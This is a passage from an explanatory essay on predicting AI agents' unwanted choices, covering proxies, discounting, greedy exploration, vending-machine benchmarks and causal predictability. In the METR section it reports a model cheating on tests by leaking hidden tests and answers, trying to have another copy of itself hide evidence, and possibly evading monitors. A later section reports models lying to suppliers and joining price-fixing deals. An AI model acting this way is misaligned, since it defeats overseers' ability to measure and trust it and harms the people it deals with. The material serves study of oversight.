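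These figures are much more useful for predicting overruns across a group of projects than for any one of them. Since nearly half of all projects stay on budget, a prediction that a particular project will overrun will be right only a little more than half the time. A few disasters also account for much of the average overrun. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes Flyvbjerg and Gardner's finding that 18% of IT projects run more than 50% over budget, and that those projects run over by 447% on average. Those projects alone add about 80 percentage points to the average overrun for all IT projects. The overseer can set aside money for such disasters but usually can't predict which projects will need it.

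Flyvbjerg's method for using the records is *reference class forecasting*. Planners choose a class of similar finished projects, look up how far costs exceeded estimates, and adjust the new estimate to match. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), the British transport department and treasury decided in 2004 to use it for large transport projects, which was probably its first practical use. In one category, 80% of past projects had overrun by 32% or less, so a planner who accepts a 20% risk of an overrun would add 32%. For rail, *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), also by Flyvbjerg, recommends adding 40% to the estimate even if investors accept a 50% risk.

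The overseer can make this correction without knowing why the estimates are low. Planners may be too optimistic. But if governments favour the proposals that look cheapest, the optimizer's curse would also produce some overrun, even if every estimate were honest and right on average. Contractors face the similar *winner's curse*, because the lowest bidder is likely to be the one who most underestimated the cost. The past record includes all of these effects, so the overseer can use it to correct for them together as long as planners keep estimating and choosing in the same way.

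It is harder to conclude that the projects were bad choices. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, points out that the records cover only construction costs and first-year demand. They leave out running costs and wider benefits, and they don't put a value on the demand. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecasts typically overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by about 50% to 200%. But if a forecast ratio of 3 was 200% too high, the true ratio was 1, and the project still broke even. Välilä's simulations also suggest that errors this large don't necessarily mean a project did more harm than good.

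ENR reports that in about 20% of projects, unexpectedly high benefits more than made up for the cost overruns. The benefits of Denmark's Great Belt bridge exceeded the forecast by 90%, double its cost overrun. An overseer who cancelled every project with a predictable overrun would have cancelled this bridge.

### Proxies that leave something out

In all these cases the agent shares the overseer's goal but misjudges how much an option will contribute to it. Searching harder usually still helps. If the van's software compares 100 routes instead of 10, using raw estimates and the same spread of true values as before, it estimates its chosen route at 11.09 points and gets 7.55. The shortfall is larger than with 10 routes, but the trips are worth 1.37 points more.

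A *proxy* is a measurable goal that stands in for what the overseer really wants. When software optimises a proxy, a more thorough search can lead to worse choices. Suppose the office tells the software to minimise delivery time and forgets to mention wear on the van. A better search will find rougher and rougher short cuts. Better estimates won't help, because the software may already estimate delivery time perfectly. It chooses routes the office doesn't want because its goal leaves out the wear.

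*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this must happen. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The person gives the agent a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the agent changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as possible.

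Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four amounts can total at most 100, a limit that represents people's limited attention. The designer puts only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure.

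For example, suppose revenue and engagement both start at 2, and diversity and well-being both start at about 6.8, giving the designer a total of 17.6. As the system shifts attention evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four stand at 5. The system keeps going because the proxy is still rising. If diversity and well-being can't go below 0, the system stops when they reach it, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each. The total is then 14.1, which is worse for the designer than the original ranking.

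Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise its proxy score. This applies even to attributes the person cares about a great deal, because the agent gives them no weight.

The end state isn't always bad for the person, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the losses to outweigh the gains. For every level of utility, the achievable states that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, and something missing from the proxy can fall low enough, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually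 leaves the person below any given level of utility. The usual reason is diminishing returns. The first extra point of revenue may be worth the loss of diversity it causes, but the hundredth probably isn't.

An overseer could use this result without knowing how the agent searches or which attributes the designer left out. But the overseer has to know that the attributes compete for the same resources, and how low the missing ones can go. If they can't fall far, as in the numerical example, the damage is limited. The theorem also doesn't predict when the harm will occur. In the example, everything improves at first, so an overseer who saw only the early results would have good reason to think the agent was doing well.

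The paper proposes two solutions. One is an agent that keeps every attribute missing from the proxy exactly as it was, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard to arrange when those attributes are many and unknown. The other is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the agent might waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. But if it gives up one thing only in order to gain another, the person can put the attributes that currently matter most in the proxy, and change them before the agent moves too far. In the example, the person would stop the agent or change the proxy when all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the person's reaction time, so an overseer who gets information late is less likely to be able to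 use this method.

### Proxies that are accurate on average

Designers can also have an agent learn its proxy from examples of what people approve of. The agent can still behave badly even if tests show that the average gap between the proxy's scores and people's own judgements is small.

Suppose a learned score gives the correct value for 999 out of 1,000 routes, none of which is worth more than 10. The last route runs along a riverbank and is worth −20, but its score is +30. The average error is only 0.05 points. An agent that picks the highest score will take the riverbank route every time, though one that picks at random would almost never take it. An overseer who checks 100 routes at random has a 90% chance of missing the error.

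This resembles the optimizer's curse, because maximising picks out the error in both cases. The difference is in how the agent treats a surprisingly high score. If it takes the score as evidence of what the overseer wants, a 30 on a list where everything else is below 10 should make it suspicious, and it can lower the score or ask. If the score is its goal, it has no reason to doubt the 30. The overseer can foresee that such an agent will find large errors in its favour if there are any, but not where on the list they are.

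### A test score that a model can cheat

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On its usual test setup, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated.

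METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Passing the tests is a proxy for solving the problem, and both were ways to pass without solving it.

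The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set are meant to take 16 hours or more.

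Part of the difficulty is a missing outcome, as with the New York judges. Nobody knows whether the model would have solved the tasks it cheated on if it had worked honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes it would have solved none of them, and counting every one as a success assumes it would have solved them all. If METR caught all the cheating, the figure for honest work probably lies between 11.3 and 270 hours. Any cheating METR missed would have raised even the lowest figure.

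An evaluator can foresee before testing that this error won't lower the score, because accepting exploits as solutions can only turn failures into successes. Foreseeing which tasks a model will exploit is much harder, since that depends on bugs the evaluator hasn't found. METR adds that the rate of cheating can also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol may not hold in other tests.

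METR still reached a conclusion about the model, partly by taking something like an outside view. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports changing none of its conclusions as a result.

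The number of incidents an overseer detects can itself become a misleading proxy. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour, and that the misbehaviour was fairly open. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR therefore approves of OpenAI not training its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, because this reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. It adds that testing a model before release cannot establish whether training has only made it better at evading its monitors, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

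## Good steps that add up to a bad result

A small bias may do almost no harm in a single choice but a great deal when repeated a hundred days in a row. An overseer who knows about the bias can estimate the total harm without observing the conditions on any of those days. A bad course of action can therefore be easier to predict than a bad choice on a given day.

Suppose it is the dry season, so the fast road is worth 10 points every day and the slow road 4. Each fast trip also damages the embankment beside the road, and the repair subtracts 12 points ten days later. An overseer who cares about next week as much as today would never use the fast road, because each trip gains 6 points over the slow road and then loses 12.

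### Costs too far ahead to matter

Agents that plan over time usually give less weight to later results. They commonly multiply a result by a *discount factor* once for every step they have to wait. With a factor of 0.9, 20 points in ten steps count as $20 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 7, so the agent would rather have 10 points now. It would pass up those 10 points only if the 20 were at most six steps away.

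This agent counts the repair as only 4.2 points, so each fast trip looks like a gain of 1.8 over the slow road. From the eleventh day on, a repair bill arrives every morning, and the van makes 10 − 12 = −2 a day instead of the 4 it could have made on the slow road. These losses don't change the agent's choice, because today's bill is for a trip it made ten days ago and will arrive whichever road it takes now.

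An agent that doesn't discount but plans only nine days ahead will also take the fast road, because the repair falls outside its plan. It would do so even if the repair took away 1,000 points, while the discounting agent gives up the fast road once the repair takes away more than about 17. If discounting is part of the discounting agent's utility function, its fast trips are unwanted choices rather than mistakes. The agent with the short plan values the repair fully, so its fast trips are mistakes unless the effort of planning further ahead would outweigh the savings.

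To make these forecasts, the overseer needs to know the discount factor or the planning horizon, roughly when the losses will occur, and how long each step is. If the software makes ten decisions a day and discounts by a factor of 0.9 at each one, a loss five days away counts for about half a percent of its real size.

### Never trying the other road

An agent that looks only one step ahead also has no reason to learn anything. Suppose it knows that one road is worth 5 points on every trip, and that an unfamiliar road is equally likely to be always worth 2 or always worth 7. The unfamiliar road's expected value is 4.5, so the agent never tries it and collects 250 points over 50 trips. If it tried the unfamiliar road once and then kept to the better of the two, it would collect 298.5 on average.

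In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found much the same behaviour in language models. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on a game with a row of buttons that paid different amounts on average. Each model had 50 presses. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the larger two tried 6.5. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten presses. With 20 buttons, the larger models tried only 45% of them.

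If a model tries 45% of the buttons, and its early presses are unrelated to which button gives the highest reward, it has a 55% chance of never trying the best one. An overseer can work this out without knowing any button's reward.

The largest model often failed to explore even when it was given a better method. Schmied and colleagues asked it to use UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard method that scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus for buttons the player has rarely pressed. The model's written working identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, the model still pressed the best button it had already tried 58% of the time, and the one its working favoured only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) An overseer would have predicted these presses better by assuming the model would choose a familiar button than by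 relying on its written working.

Making the models try every button at the start was the simplest remedy and the most effective, and it brought the largest model close to UCB's performance. Training the smallest model on the game's rewards raised the share of buttons it tried by 12%, and adding a bonus for trying new buttons during training raised it further.

### Plans that the agent will drop

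An agent with a fixed discount factor at least keeps to its plans. With a factor of 0.9, it prefers 15 points to getting 10 points three steps sooner, whether the 10 points are ten steps away or available now. An agent with hyperbolic discounting, the bias behind the detours around the donut shop, divides each reward by 1 plus the delay, so its preference can change as the rewards get closer.

Suppose the van can spend a certain day on a delivery worth 10 points, or at a garage for a service that brings 15 points three days later. Ten days ahead, the agent compares

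$$\frac{10}{1+10}\approx 0.91 \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{15}{1+13}\approx 1.07$$

and books the garage. When the day comes, the delivery is worth the full 10, while the service is worth 15/4 = 3.75, so the agent would make the delivery.

The overseer can also work out when the agent will switch. If the day is $d$ days away, the two options tie when 10/(1 + $d$) = 15/(4 + $d$), which gives $d$ = 5. The agent will book garage visits more than five days ahead and cancel each one four days before. Someone who sees only the booking calendar can predict the cancellations.

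An outsider could also profit from this pattern. Ten days ahead, the agent would give the outsider 0.1 points to swap the delivery for the garage. On the day, it would give 6 points to swap back, since 10 − 6 is more than 3.75. It would then have the delivery it started with and 6.1 fewer points.

An agent that foresees its change of mind may behave differently. Ten days ahead, it would pay a little for a booking it can't cancel. If the garage offers no such booking, the agent will cancel just like one that doesn't foresee the change. The overseer therefore needs to know what commitments are available as well as how the agent discounts. The overseer could also supply the commitment by refusing late cancellations.

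It is harder to say whether the cancellation is a mistake. The agent prefers the garage ten days ahead and the delivery on the day, so its "own standard" depends on which day's preferences are used. An overseer who values a point equally whenever it arrives loses 5 points from each cancellation, so the overseer can still call it unwanted.

### Betting everything on good odds

An agent can predictably ruin itself even if it isn't short-sighted. Suppose an agent starts with 1 point and can bet in each of 20 rounds. Each bet has a 60% chance of winning the amount staked and a 40% chance of losing it. The agent plans all 20 rounds perfectly, doesn't discount, and maximises its expected final wealth.

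If it stakes a fraction $f$ of its wealth, its expected wealth after the round is multiplied by

$$0.6(1+f)+0.4(1-f)=1+0.2f$$

This is largest when $f$ is 1, so the agent stakes everything in every round. Its expected wealth grows by 20% a round and reaches $1.2^{20}$, about 38 times the start. But a single loss leaves it with nothing, and the probability of winning all 20 bets is $0.6^{20}$, about one in 27,000. The high average comes entirely from that case, in which the agent ends with more than a million points.

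The *Kelly stake*, named after the researcher John Kelly, instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Each doubling of wealth then adds the same utility, however rich the agent is. The function to maximise is $0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f)$. Its slope is zero when $0.6/(1+f)=0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f=0.2$.

| After 20 rounds, starting with 1 point | Stake everything | Stake 20% |
|---|---|---|
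| Average wealth | 38 | 2.2 |
| Median wealth | 0 | 1.5 |
| Best possible result | 1,048,576 | 38 |
| Chance of having nothing | 99.996% | 0% |

An agent that bets the Kelly stake still has about a one-in-four chance of losing at least a third of its wealth over the 20 rounds.

Staking everything is an unwanted choice but not a mistake, because no other plan gives this agent a higher expected utility. The fault is in its utility function, in which the millionth point adds as much as the first, although its owner would much rather avoid ruin. If the agent's utility were the logarithm of its wealth, staking everything would be an extreme mistake, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

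The overseer can predict the ruin without knowing the exact odds. If nothing limits its stakes, an agent that maximises expected wealth will stake everything on any bet that is better than even. Even with a 90% chance of winning each bet, it would have only a 12% chance of surviving 20 rounds.

Some overseers might want the gamble, though. Someone who ran a million of these agents, each starting with 1 point and making its own independent bets, could expect about 37 of them to survive with a million points each. But if the agents were copies of one program betting on the same events, they would nearly always go broke together.

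### Paying not to know

Good's theorem, that free evidence never hurts on average, doesn't cover agents with imprecise beliefs. Some of these agents use a range of probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, show that such an agent can do worse after learning something relevant. In their example, a doctor must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which.

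A van can illustrate their simplest numerical example. Each morning, exactly one of two roads is flooded, the west road on two mornings in three and the east road on one in three. The agent must take one of the roads, and it loses 1 point if that road is flooded. The dashboard has a warning light, but nobody has told the agent what it means.

1. Before looking at the light, the agent considers always taking the east road. The van would then meet water on a third of mornings, whatever the light means. No other plan has a better worst case.
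2. The agent looks and sees that the light is on. For all it knows, the light comes on only when the east road is flooded, or only when the west road is. The chance that the east road is flooded could now be anything from 0 to 1.
3. Each road therefore has a worst-case expected loss of 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected loss of 1/2, whichever road is flooded, so the agent tosses a coin.
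4. If the light is off, the same reasoning again leads the agent to toss a coin.

The van now meets water on half of all mornings, because 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. Over 300 mornings, it meets 150 floods instead of 100. The agent can work this out in advance, so it would give up as much as 1/6 of a point each morning to have someone cover the light. Grünwald and Halpern point out that in 2004 Teddy Seidenfeld also described this willingness to give something up to stay ignorant.

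Seidenfeld sees the behaviour as evidence of a flaw in choosing by the worst case after each observation. Grünwald and Halpern recommend ignoring the light. They prove that this gives the best worst case if the agent knows nothing about how the observation relates to the outcome, and if how bad an error is doesn't depend on what the agent observed. If the agent learned that the light was an 80% gauge, ignoring it would discard useful information.

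Assuming a single probability doesn't always solve the problem either. Grünwald and Halpern also study an agent that starts by treating every possible link between the observation and the outcome as equally likely. In one of their cases there is no link, the two outcomes are equally common, and one kind of error causes 1.4 times as much loss as the other. After four past cases, the agent has about a 35% chance of seeing a link strong enough to change its choice. Its expected loss is 14% higher than if it had ignored the observation, though the harm disappears as it sees more cases. The agent expects to gain from using the observation, but an overseer who knows that the observation is unrelated to the outcome can predict that it won't.

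A safe option can also remove the danger. In the original road example, a worst-case agent would take the slow road whether the light was on, off or covered, so the light would do no harm.

### Running vending machines for months

Simulated businesses test whether AI agents' steps add up to a good result over time. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five recent language models each run 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Each model chose from 1,372 products, set prices and ordered stock, which took three days to arrive. Sending someone to fill a machine cost 35 yuan. For comparison, the researchers wrote a fixed rule that restocks each machine weekly and sets stock levels from the past 30 days of sales.

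GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule in all three of its runs. The other four models never beat the rule in their 12 runs, although every run made a profit.

| Agent | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Profit lost through pricing (yuan per machine per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 30.18 |
| Fixed rule | 211 | 0.17% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 4.22 |
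| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 3.29 |

An overseer who graded individual steps would have ranked these agents wrongly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and had the smallest pricing losses, yet it finished fourth of the five models. Its machines were about a third full on average and completely empty a quarter of the time, and an empty machine has no stock to waste or prices to get wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol, which clearly won, had by far the largest pricing losses. The pricing measure takes each machine's products and stock as given, so it doesn't count the sales an agent loses by stocking too little.

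Some runs also show how reasonable-looking steps become expensive. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent someone to a campus machine on two consecutive days. The second visit cost 35 yuan and added only four items to a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the first. Filling a gap on a shelf is sensible when visits are cheap, but at 35 yuan each, visiting a machine every working day would cost about 4,500 yuan over the 180 days, compared with about 900 for weekly visits. An overseer who knew the fee, and knew that the agent reacts to every small gap, could have predicted the waste without seeing any sales figures.

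The models mostly didn't improve with experience. Shi and colleagues compared days 16–45 with days 136–165 and found that daily growth in assets had fallen in 13 of the 15 runs. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash asked for more stock than the warehouse held, corrected the error, and repeated it five days later. In another, Kimi K3 reordered the same bundle of 21 products six times. The last order included 80 units of a product that had not sold during that period, even though the warehouse already held 2,158 units of it.

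Conditions such as the weather also changed, so the fall in growth doesn't prove that the agents failed to learn. The test also used only one simulated world, and its designers chose how strongly customers react to prices without checking this against real sales. The test is good evidence that these agents can do worse than a simple rule, but it doesn't show how often they would in a real business.

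### When a known weakness disappears

A claim that a particular agent has a particular weakness can become false with the next version, but the arithmetic in these examples will still hold. Any agent that discounts by 0.9 per step counts a penalty ten steps away at about a third of its size.

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), which tests models on running a single vending machine, every model had some runs that went off course, and these rarely recovered. In the worst run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model couldn't stock its machine, sent emails announcing that the business had closed, and then protested about "unauthorized fees" when the simulation kept charging it. An overseer could expect a breakdown eventually but couldn't easily tell when, because the breakdowns had no clear connection with the model running out of room for its past messages.

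Andon Labs, the company that made the test, has since released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. The company reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. An overseer should no longer expect these models to break down partway through just because the task is long.

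Vending-Bench scores have risen quickly. Each model starts with $500, and the latest averages in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) include $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. Grok 4.3 ended with $35, while Grok 4.7 ended with $10,537. Newer models don't always do better, though. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5's $11,182. The best models still seem to miss most of the available profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year.

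It is less clear whether newer models still choose greedily. Schmied and colleagues found that one related weakness largely disappeared as models grew. When one button appeared repeatedly in the history, the smallest Gemma2 model pressed it 96% of the time, however small the reward, while the largest did so 14% of the time. The largest model was still greedy, though. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to apply to bigger models, but they tested none above 27 billion parameters. An overseer of a newer agent therefore has good reason to test it for greed, but shouldn't assume that it will fail.

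New versions can also gain or lose faults. Andon Labs had used earlier GPT models as its example of good scores without misconduct, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model it caught lying to suppliers. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its games against other agents, while Opus 5.5 considered such deals about thirty times and never took part. An overseer who expected each new model to behave like earlier ones from the same developer would have been wrong in both cases.

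## Predicting choices in conditions not yet observed

An overseer may know exactly how an agent behaves in ordinary conditions and still be unable to predict what it will do when conditions change. The agent's choices in new conditions depend on its beliefs about what causes what, and agents with different beliefs can behave identically until the change.

Suppose a lamp stands beside the fast road, and a sensor in the river lights it when the water is high. The lamp is lit on 40% of mornings. The road floods on 60% of those mornings and on 10% of the rest, which gives the usual 30% overall. An agent that sees only the lamp should take the slow road when the lamp is lit, because the fast road is then worth −8. When the lamp is dark, the fast road is worth 7, so the agent should take it.

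Two agents have made the same choice every morning. Then workers disconnect the lamp, so it will always be dark, and tell both agents. The agent that understands the wiring ignores the lamp, goes back to the 30% base rate of flooding, and takes the slow road for 4 points. The agent that thinks the lamp causes the floods expects water on only 10% of mornings, so it takes the fast road every day, expecting an average of 7 points and getting 1.

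Researchers describe such beliefs with a *causal model*, which lists what determines each thing in a situation. An *intervention* sets one of those things from outside and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the agent understands the wiring, its model implies that seeing the lamp dark is evidence that a flood is less likely, but that darkening the lamp has no effect on the river. If the agent thinks the lamp causes floods, its model implies that darkening the lamp prevents most of them.

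### What a record of choices can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an overseer can predict in such cases. They assume the agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model the overseer can't see. The overseer has a record of the circumstances, the agent's choices and the results. The record must include every option, so an agent that had never tried the slow road would first have to be made to try it.

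Their main assumption is *grounding*, which means that the agent is right about the effects of its own decisions in the environment where it was trained. Both van agents are grounded, since each knows how often a trip on either road goes well when the lamp is on and when it is off. But a grounded agent may be wrong about the effects of anything other than its own decisions, such as disconnecting a lamp.

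Even grounding may be a lot to assume of a language model. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict events in simulated worlds with several agents, found that skill at forecasting doesn't reliably carry over to predicting the effects of interventions. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but nearly all predicted its size less accurately than a baseline that assumes interventions have no effect.

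Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new condition if the overseer can rule out at least one option, and *strongly predictable* if the overseer can rule out all but one. The overseer rules out an option by showing that the agent would prefer something else under every causal model that fits the record. When there are only two options, weak and strong predictability are the same.

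Suppose the office now cares only whether a parcel arrives on time, which counts as 1, or late, which counts as 0. The company is about to order the depot to open early every day. Until now it has opened early on 90% of days, and on those days the parcel arrived on time on 90% of fast trips and 20% of slow ones. The overseer can reason as follows:

1. On the 90% of days when the depot opened early anyway, the order would have changed nothing. Those days contribute 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the fast road's success rate and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the slow road's.
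2. On the other 10% of days, nobody knows what the agent thinks early opening would have achieved. The depot may have opened late because staff were ill, in which case the parcel might have been late whatever the order said.
3. The lowest value that the agent could give the fast road therefore assumes failure on all of those days, which leaves 0.81. The highest value it could give the slow road assumes success on all of them, which makes 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28.
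4. Since 0.81 − 0.28 = 0.53 is more than zero, the agent must prefer the fast road, and the overseer can rule out the slow one.

If the depot had opened early on only 50% of days, the lowest value for the fast road would be 0.45 and the highest for the slow road would be 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. The difference is −0.15, so the overseer could not rule out either road. With these success rates, the overseer can rule out the slow road only if the depot has opened early on more than about 59% of days.

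In general, let $P_A(z)$ be how often the new condition $z$ already held when the agent chose option A, and let $q_A$ be the average utility of A on those occasions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overseer can rule out B in favour of A if and only if

$$q_A\,P_A(z)\;>\;q_B\,P_B(z)+1-P_B(z)$$

This is the paper's first theorem, restricted to an agent that sees nothing before it chooses. The full version also covers an agent that first observes something, such as a gauge reading. The "only if" matters most to an overseer because when the inequality fails, some causal model fits the whole record and would still lead the agent to choose B. A longer record of the same kind therefore can't help.

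### A medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Doctors are considering the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Of the patients in the system's training, 40% already had that blood pressure, and for them treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time.

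The overseer can't rule out either treatment, although treatment 1 looks like the safe forecast. The system could value treatment 1 as low as 0.4 and treatment 0 as high as 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, a difference of −0.4. It could also value treatment 0 as low as 0.2 and treatment 1 as high as 1.0, a difference of −0.8. The overseer could rule out a treatment only if one of these differences were above zero.

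Bellot and colleagues give two causal models to prove it. Both fit the training data perfectly and differ only about the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. In one model, treatment 1 works for 80% of all patients on the drug and treatment 0 works for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Systems with these two models would have left the same record but would treat the new patients differently.

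The overseer learns something from the record, because without it the difference could be as low as −1. A little more evidence about the system's beliefs might answer the question.

### More environments and looser assumptions

Training in several environments makes an agent easier to predict. Suppose the new condition is that the depot opens early and the loading bay is clear. In the ordinary records, both held on 50% of days, which is too few to rule anything out if the success rates are again 90% and 20%. But the company once ran a trial in which it ordered the early opening, and the bay happened to be clear on 90% of those days. If the success rates on those days were the same, the trial records alone give a difference of 0.53. Bellot and colleagues prove that the overseer may take the best limit for each option from any of the environments, as long as the agent is grounded in all of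 them.

Bellot and colleagues also relax grounding. If the medical system's beliefs may differ from the true frequencies by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance, the largest gap in the probability of any event), the two figures fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They found the new figures by random sampling, which tends to miss the worst case. An exact calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9. In the depot example, the same allowance reduces the margin from 0.53 to 0.33, which is still enough for the overseer to rule out the slow road.

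An agent may also fail to notice small differences between options. For example, if it reliably rejects an option only when another is better by at least 0.1, the overseer needs a margin above 0.1 instead of above zero.

An agent that has learned a slightly different goal is harder to allow for. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the medical system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient. Under this assumption, the figures become −0.64 and −0.82. But the assumption alone can never rule anything out, because it doesn't limit how often the system counts a sick patient as healthy. In the depot example, the margin would be about 0.38 if the van's goal agreed with the office's on at least 90% of late deliveries and at least 90% of punctual ones.

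Knowing what causes what also helps. If the overseer knew that the agent saw no hidden common cause, such as staff illness, of late openings and late parcels, it could infer that the agent would expect 90% and 20% success under the new order too. It could then rule out the slow road, even if the depot had rarely opened early before.

### When nobody knows what has changed

In these examples, the overseer and the agent both know exactly what the new condition is. Suppose instead that the office tells the agent only that something about the depot will be different next week. Bellot and colleagues prove that the overseer then cannot rule out any choice, whatever the record contains. For any two options, some causal model that fits the record gives one a value of 0 and the other a value of 1.

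Partial information about the change restores some limits on the differences between treatments. In a variation on the medical example, the system moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in training, for unknown biological reasons. If the system learns the 90% figure, the differences can be no lower than −0.55 and −1, but these limits are still too low to rule out either treatment. The formula used to calculate them is also conservative, so an agent might be predictable even when the formula doesn't show it.

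An overseer can't infer all of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even when conditions stay the same. For example, an overseer might want to know whether a lending system believes that an applicant would have fared differently as a member of another group. If a decision turns out well for 70% of applicants in one group, the system's record is consistent with it believing that the rate would have been 0%, 100%, or still 70% had those applicants belonged to another group. The overseer therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the system intends to be fair by this standard.

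### From a predicted choice to a predicted mistake

Ruling out an option lets the overseer predict a choice, but it doesn't show that the choice is bad. If the agent is grounded and shares the overseer's goals, it shows that the choice is good. The limits in the depot example apply to the real world as well as to the agent's beliefs, because the real world produced the record. If the depot opens early every day, between 81% and 91% of fast trips will be on time, compared with between 18% and 28% of slow trips, so the agent is right to avoid the slow road.

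If the overseer's goals differ from the agent's, the overseer can use the same calculation to predict an unwanted choice. In the depot example, the agent cares only about punctuality, but the overseer may also want to spare the embankment beside the fast road. The overseer can then foresee that the new order will send the van down the fast road every day.

To predict a mistake, the overseer needs to know what is wrong with the agent's causal model. As soon as the workers disconnect the lamp, an overseer who knows that the agent blames it for the floods can predict that the agent will lose 3 points a day. The loss is a mistake if the agent had access to the wiring diagram.

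*Behavioral Causal Inference* (Spiegler, 2025) studies people who mistake correlation for causation. In its main example, parents wonder whether playing chess would make their children better at mathematics. Playing has no effect, but children like chess if and only if they are good at mathematics. Having a child who is good at mathematics adds 1 to the parent's payoff, and making a child who dislikes chess play it lowers that payoff by, say, 0.5.

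Suppose 20 children in 100 like chess, and at first only those 20 play. Every player is good at mathematics and nobody else is, so a parent who mistakes the correlation for a cause thinks that chess adds a full point. Children who dislike chess lose only 0.5 points by being forced to play, so such parents make all 100 children play. The 80 who dislike it each lose 0.5 points and gain nothing, a total loss of 40 points per 100 children. An overseer who knows how these parents reason, how much forced chess harms a child, and how many children dislike it can predict that loss without knowing anything about a particular child.

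The loss then shrinks, because the parents' own choices weaken the correlation. If a share $a$ of the children who dislike chess play anyway, and a share $\gamma$ of all children like it, the benefit that parents see is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,a}$$

Parents stop pushing more children into chess when this falls to the cost of 0.5, which happens when $a$ is a quarter. Forty children then play, 20 of whom are good at mathematics, and the loss per 100 children is 10 points instead of 40.

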